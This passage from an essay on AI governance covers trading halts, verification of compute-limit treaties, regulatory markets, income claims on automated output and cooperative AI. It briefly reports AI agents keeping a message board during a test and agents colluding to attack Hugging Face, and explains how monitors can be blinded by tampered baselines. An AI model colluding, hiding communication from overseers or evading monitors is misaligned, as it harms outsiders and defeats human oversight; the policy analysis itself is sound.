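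The main objection to trading halts is that they can bring selling forward. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "magnet effect". Investors who fear being stuck with their shares sell before the halt, pushing the price closer to the level that triggers it. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that Chen, Petukhov and colleagues tested this on E-mini futures trading from 2013 to 2020 and found that prices swung more and trading increased as the market neared a halt. But WFE found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020.

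China's experience fits the objection better. In January 2016 it introduced a trading halt at 5%, a tighter limit than the American one, even though Chinese share prices normally move more. The rule stopped trading on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues also judge that these halts failed in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*.

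Prices tend to swing more in any large fall, with or without a halt ahead, so it's hard to isolate the magnet effect, in which a nearby limit attracts selling. One test could use a rule change from October 2020, when the Chicago exchange moved its overnight limit for E-minis from a 5% fall to 7%. If the effect exists, selling should have sped up near 5% before the change and near 7% afterwards. Falls of that size are rare, so a convincing answer might take many years. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call these halts "ill-understood and understudied".

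A similar limit could apply to purchases by AI agents. Suppose an online marketplace stops all agents for ten minutes once they place 10,000 orders in a minute. An agent that sees the count approaching 10,000 has a reason to order early, as a nervous investor does. A limit of five orders a minute for each owner removes that reason, because other people's orders don't use up anyone's allowance. However, it wouldn't stop the agents of 100,000 owners from all buying the same thing at once, so the marketplace might need both limits. Other marketplaces would also have to adopt them, or orders could move elsewhere, as they did in 2010 when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares.

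### Agreements not to race

Pauses are most useful in an emergency, but a race between developers can continue for years. An agreement to limit training could remove the reason to race if each side could see that the others were keeping to it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing such agreements and divides enforcement into three tasks: catching forbidden work in known data centres, keeping track of new chips and finding hidden data centres.

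They consider the first two manageable. Inspectors could cut the power to a known data centre as a last resort. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only one company makes the machines it needs. The main weakness is that data centres could be hidden.

How much a hidden data centre matters depends on where the limit is set. Four of the proposals would ban training that uses more than a set number of calculations, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ depending on the proposal. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach these limits, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. Sizes are measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

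| Number of chips | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | A very large site that is difficult to hide | 7 hours | 290 days |
| **10,000** | Cooling equipment too large for an ordinary building of that size | 3 days | 8 years |
| **1,000** | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| **100** | A unit that fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 790 years |

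Satellites can usually find sites with 10,000 chips or more if nobody has tried to hide them. A smaller site would need at least eight years to break the loosest limit on calculations, but could break the strictest within days or weeks. The loosest limit is therefore much easier to verify, though it permits more powerful models. That limit may not stay adequate for long, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer calculations. If the number of calculations needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to fall to 10²⁴ within ten years.

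Concealment makes the task harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten sites with 100,000 chips each. But intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public researchers can.

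In 2026 the tools for checking known chips ranged from paperwork to laboratory prototypes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report twice a year how much computing each customer used. They would calculate this by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of their capacity the customer used and the length of use. This method needs no new hardware, but it relies on the companies' own records. A customer could also finish a month-long training run five months before the report was due.

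A physical sensor could detect hidden training much faster. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that one chip drew during permitted work, then looked for departures from that pattern. When training alternated with permitted work, the method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within about three seconds. The test used a single chip and a small model, so it doesn't show that the method would work across a data centre whose operator kept adapting to it.

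Other tools are further from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most still require research and development. These include meters built into chips, proof of what a training run involved, and hardware off-switches. An agreement might also have to restrict research on better algorithms, which leaves fewer physical traces. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but says that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable.

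Governments have not yet agreed to anything these tools could verify. The United States and China arranged a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, but neither has enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi later agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in major military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

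### Finding and fixing harm sooner

Governments can also shorten the correction delay within their own countries. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would set a goal, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find faster and cheaper methods. Critch endorses this competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. If one regulator failed, another could take over its work.

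But companies might hire whichever regulator was most lenient. The government could respond by withdrawing the licences of regulators with poor results. This should work for frequent harms such as car accidents, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a lenient regulator allows a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, and a strict one only 0.1%. After ten years there is still about a 90% chance that nothing has gone wrong under the lenient regulator, so its record would probably look as good as the strict one's. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results, so it would need much of the expertise it had hoped the regulators would supply.

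Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees while a model is in training. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* contrasts this with China's binding rules, which let officials inspect training data and algorithms but give no outside evaluator a continuing role in development. An evaluator inside the company could find a problem months before the model's release. But OpenAI staff found the agents' message board in June 2026 and let the test continue, so an outside evaluator would need the power to stop a test, or at least a direct line to someone who would stop it.

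Governments also need to hear about incidents quickly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says the United States and China would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law specifically requires such reports, and that the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million.

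Automated monitors are faster still, but they can share the blind spots of the systems they watch, as language models often do. Kimpson's sensor has a related weakness because it learns what is normal from recordings made on the operator's own chips. If the operator tampers with those recordings, the sensor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors can test the alarm by running forbidden work themselves, but this reveals only some of the failures. They would do better to combine the sensor with a check that doesn't depend on the same recordings, such as rerunning part of the declared work elsewhere.

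### Keeping people's claims on output

Faster regulation could prevent many harms and still leave people without an income. If machines did most of the work, people could keep a claim on the output in two main ways. They could own shares in the machines, or the government could tax the output and pay people from the proceeds.

In the earlier example of decoupling, a machine-run sector grows so fast that it eventually prices people out of necessities. If households received a fixed share of the sector's output, the size of that share would strongly affect how long they could still afford their original necessities. The table shows how long they could do so at different shares, assuming the payments don't slow the sector's growth.

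| Share of the machine-run sector's output paid to households | When the original necessities become unaffordable |
|---|---|
| **None** | After about 34 years |
| **10%** | After about 36 years |
| **20%** | After about 40 years |
| **30%** | Never |

A payment of 10% gains people only about two years, because the price of necessities rises almost as fast as the machine-run sector grows. The share has to be close to 30%, which is what households spent on necessities at the start. A fixed sum would help even less than a small share, however generous it looked at first. A tax that also slowed the sector's growth would help people for longer than the table shows.

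The objection is that people need political power to keep these claims, and a government that needs its citizens less could stop paying. Shares may be somewhat safer than benefits, because parliament doesn't have to approve dividends every year. But courts still have to protect the shareholders, and people short of money may sell their shares unless selling is banned. If the state held the shares for everyone instead, whoever controlled the state would control the income.

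Alaska's experience partly supports both sides. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. So even people with full voting rights can lose part of such a claim. But the dividend has lasted more than 40 years, partly because voters would punish anyone who abolished it. That suggests creating the claims early, while people can still defend them with votes and strikes.

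### Keeping production tied to human needs

Critch has tried to influence what the economy produces as well as who receives the income. In a 2024 post, he explained that he works on AI in health care to strengthen an industry that exists to look after people. Such industries are more likely to keep their place in an automated economy if they use AI well. Health care also already has checks that help keep it serving patients. For example, regulators usually require evidence that a new drug helps patients before a company may sell it, so the company can't succeed by serving only machines.

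In the same example, if AI doubled the growth of everything that serves people, from 2% to 4% a year, people would become much richer, but the machine-run sector would still overtake the rest of the economy, after about 32 years instead of 28. Critch's strategy would have a larger effect if it also changed what the fastest-growing companies sold, for example by making patients more profitable customers than machines. Even then, a hospital company could fail its patients by letting its software maximise bills instead of health.

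### Helping AI systems bargain

Many of these remedies depend on agreements between competitors, which AI systems may increasingly negotiate. The field of cooperative AI studies how AI systems and people can find deals that benefit everyone involved and trust one another to keep them. Critch points to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper led by Dafoe, as a rare link between technical researchers who study how AI could threaten human survival and those who study how multiple AI systems behave together.

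A little evidence suggests that communication helps, as it did in Chupilkin's crisis games. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face also cooperated very well, at the expense of everyone outside the group. Research that only made AI systems better at working together could make such attacks more effective, so the people affected by a deal also have to be able to take part in it or block it.

Shulman objected that loyal and capable AI could itself do this research on bargaining. If so, people should concentrate on making AI loyal and leave the bargaining problems to it. This is a good reason not to spend decades on theory that AI might soon work out in a week. The objection is less convincing if governments and companies let AI negotiate for them before it is good at this research.

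Some of the work also takes time however clever the researcher is. A capable AI might quickly design a treaty that both the United States and China would accept, but people would still have to install sensors in data centres, train inspectors and persuade both governments to let them in. If that took five years and the treaty was needed in three, even a perfectly designed treaty would take effect too late.

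### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have in the economy, culture and the state. Besides the signs of decoupling discussed earlier, this would mean tracking how much of culture AI produces and how far lawmaking depends on it. Measuring all three together could reveal losses that don't show up in economic figures. For example, people might keep their incomes while officials came to rely on AI for laws that no person fully understood.

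Measurements have an effect only if someone acts on them, so a government could decide in advance what would trigger a response. For example, if AI made more than a certain share of large investment decisions without review, companies would have to restore human approval. Inspectors would have to check that these approvals were more than a formality. A country that adopted the rule alone could also lose business to others.

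Kulveit and colleagues also discuss limits on what AI may decide or own, taxes on AI revenue, and AI representatives that would speak for people. They do not claim that these measures would be enough. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.
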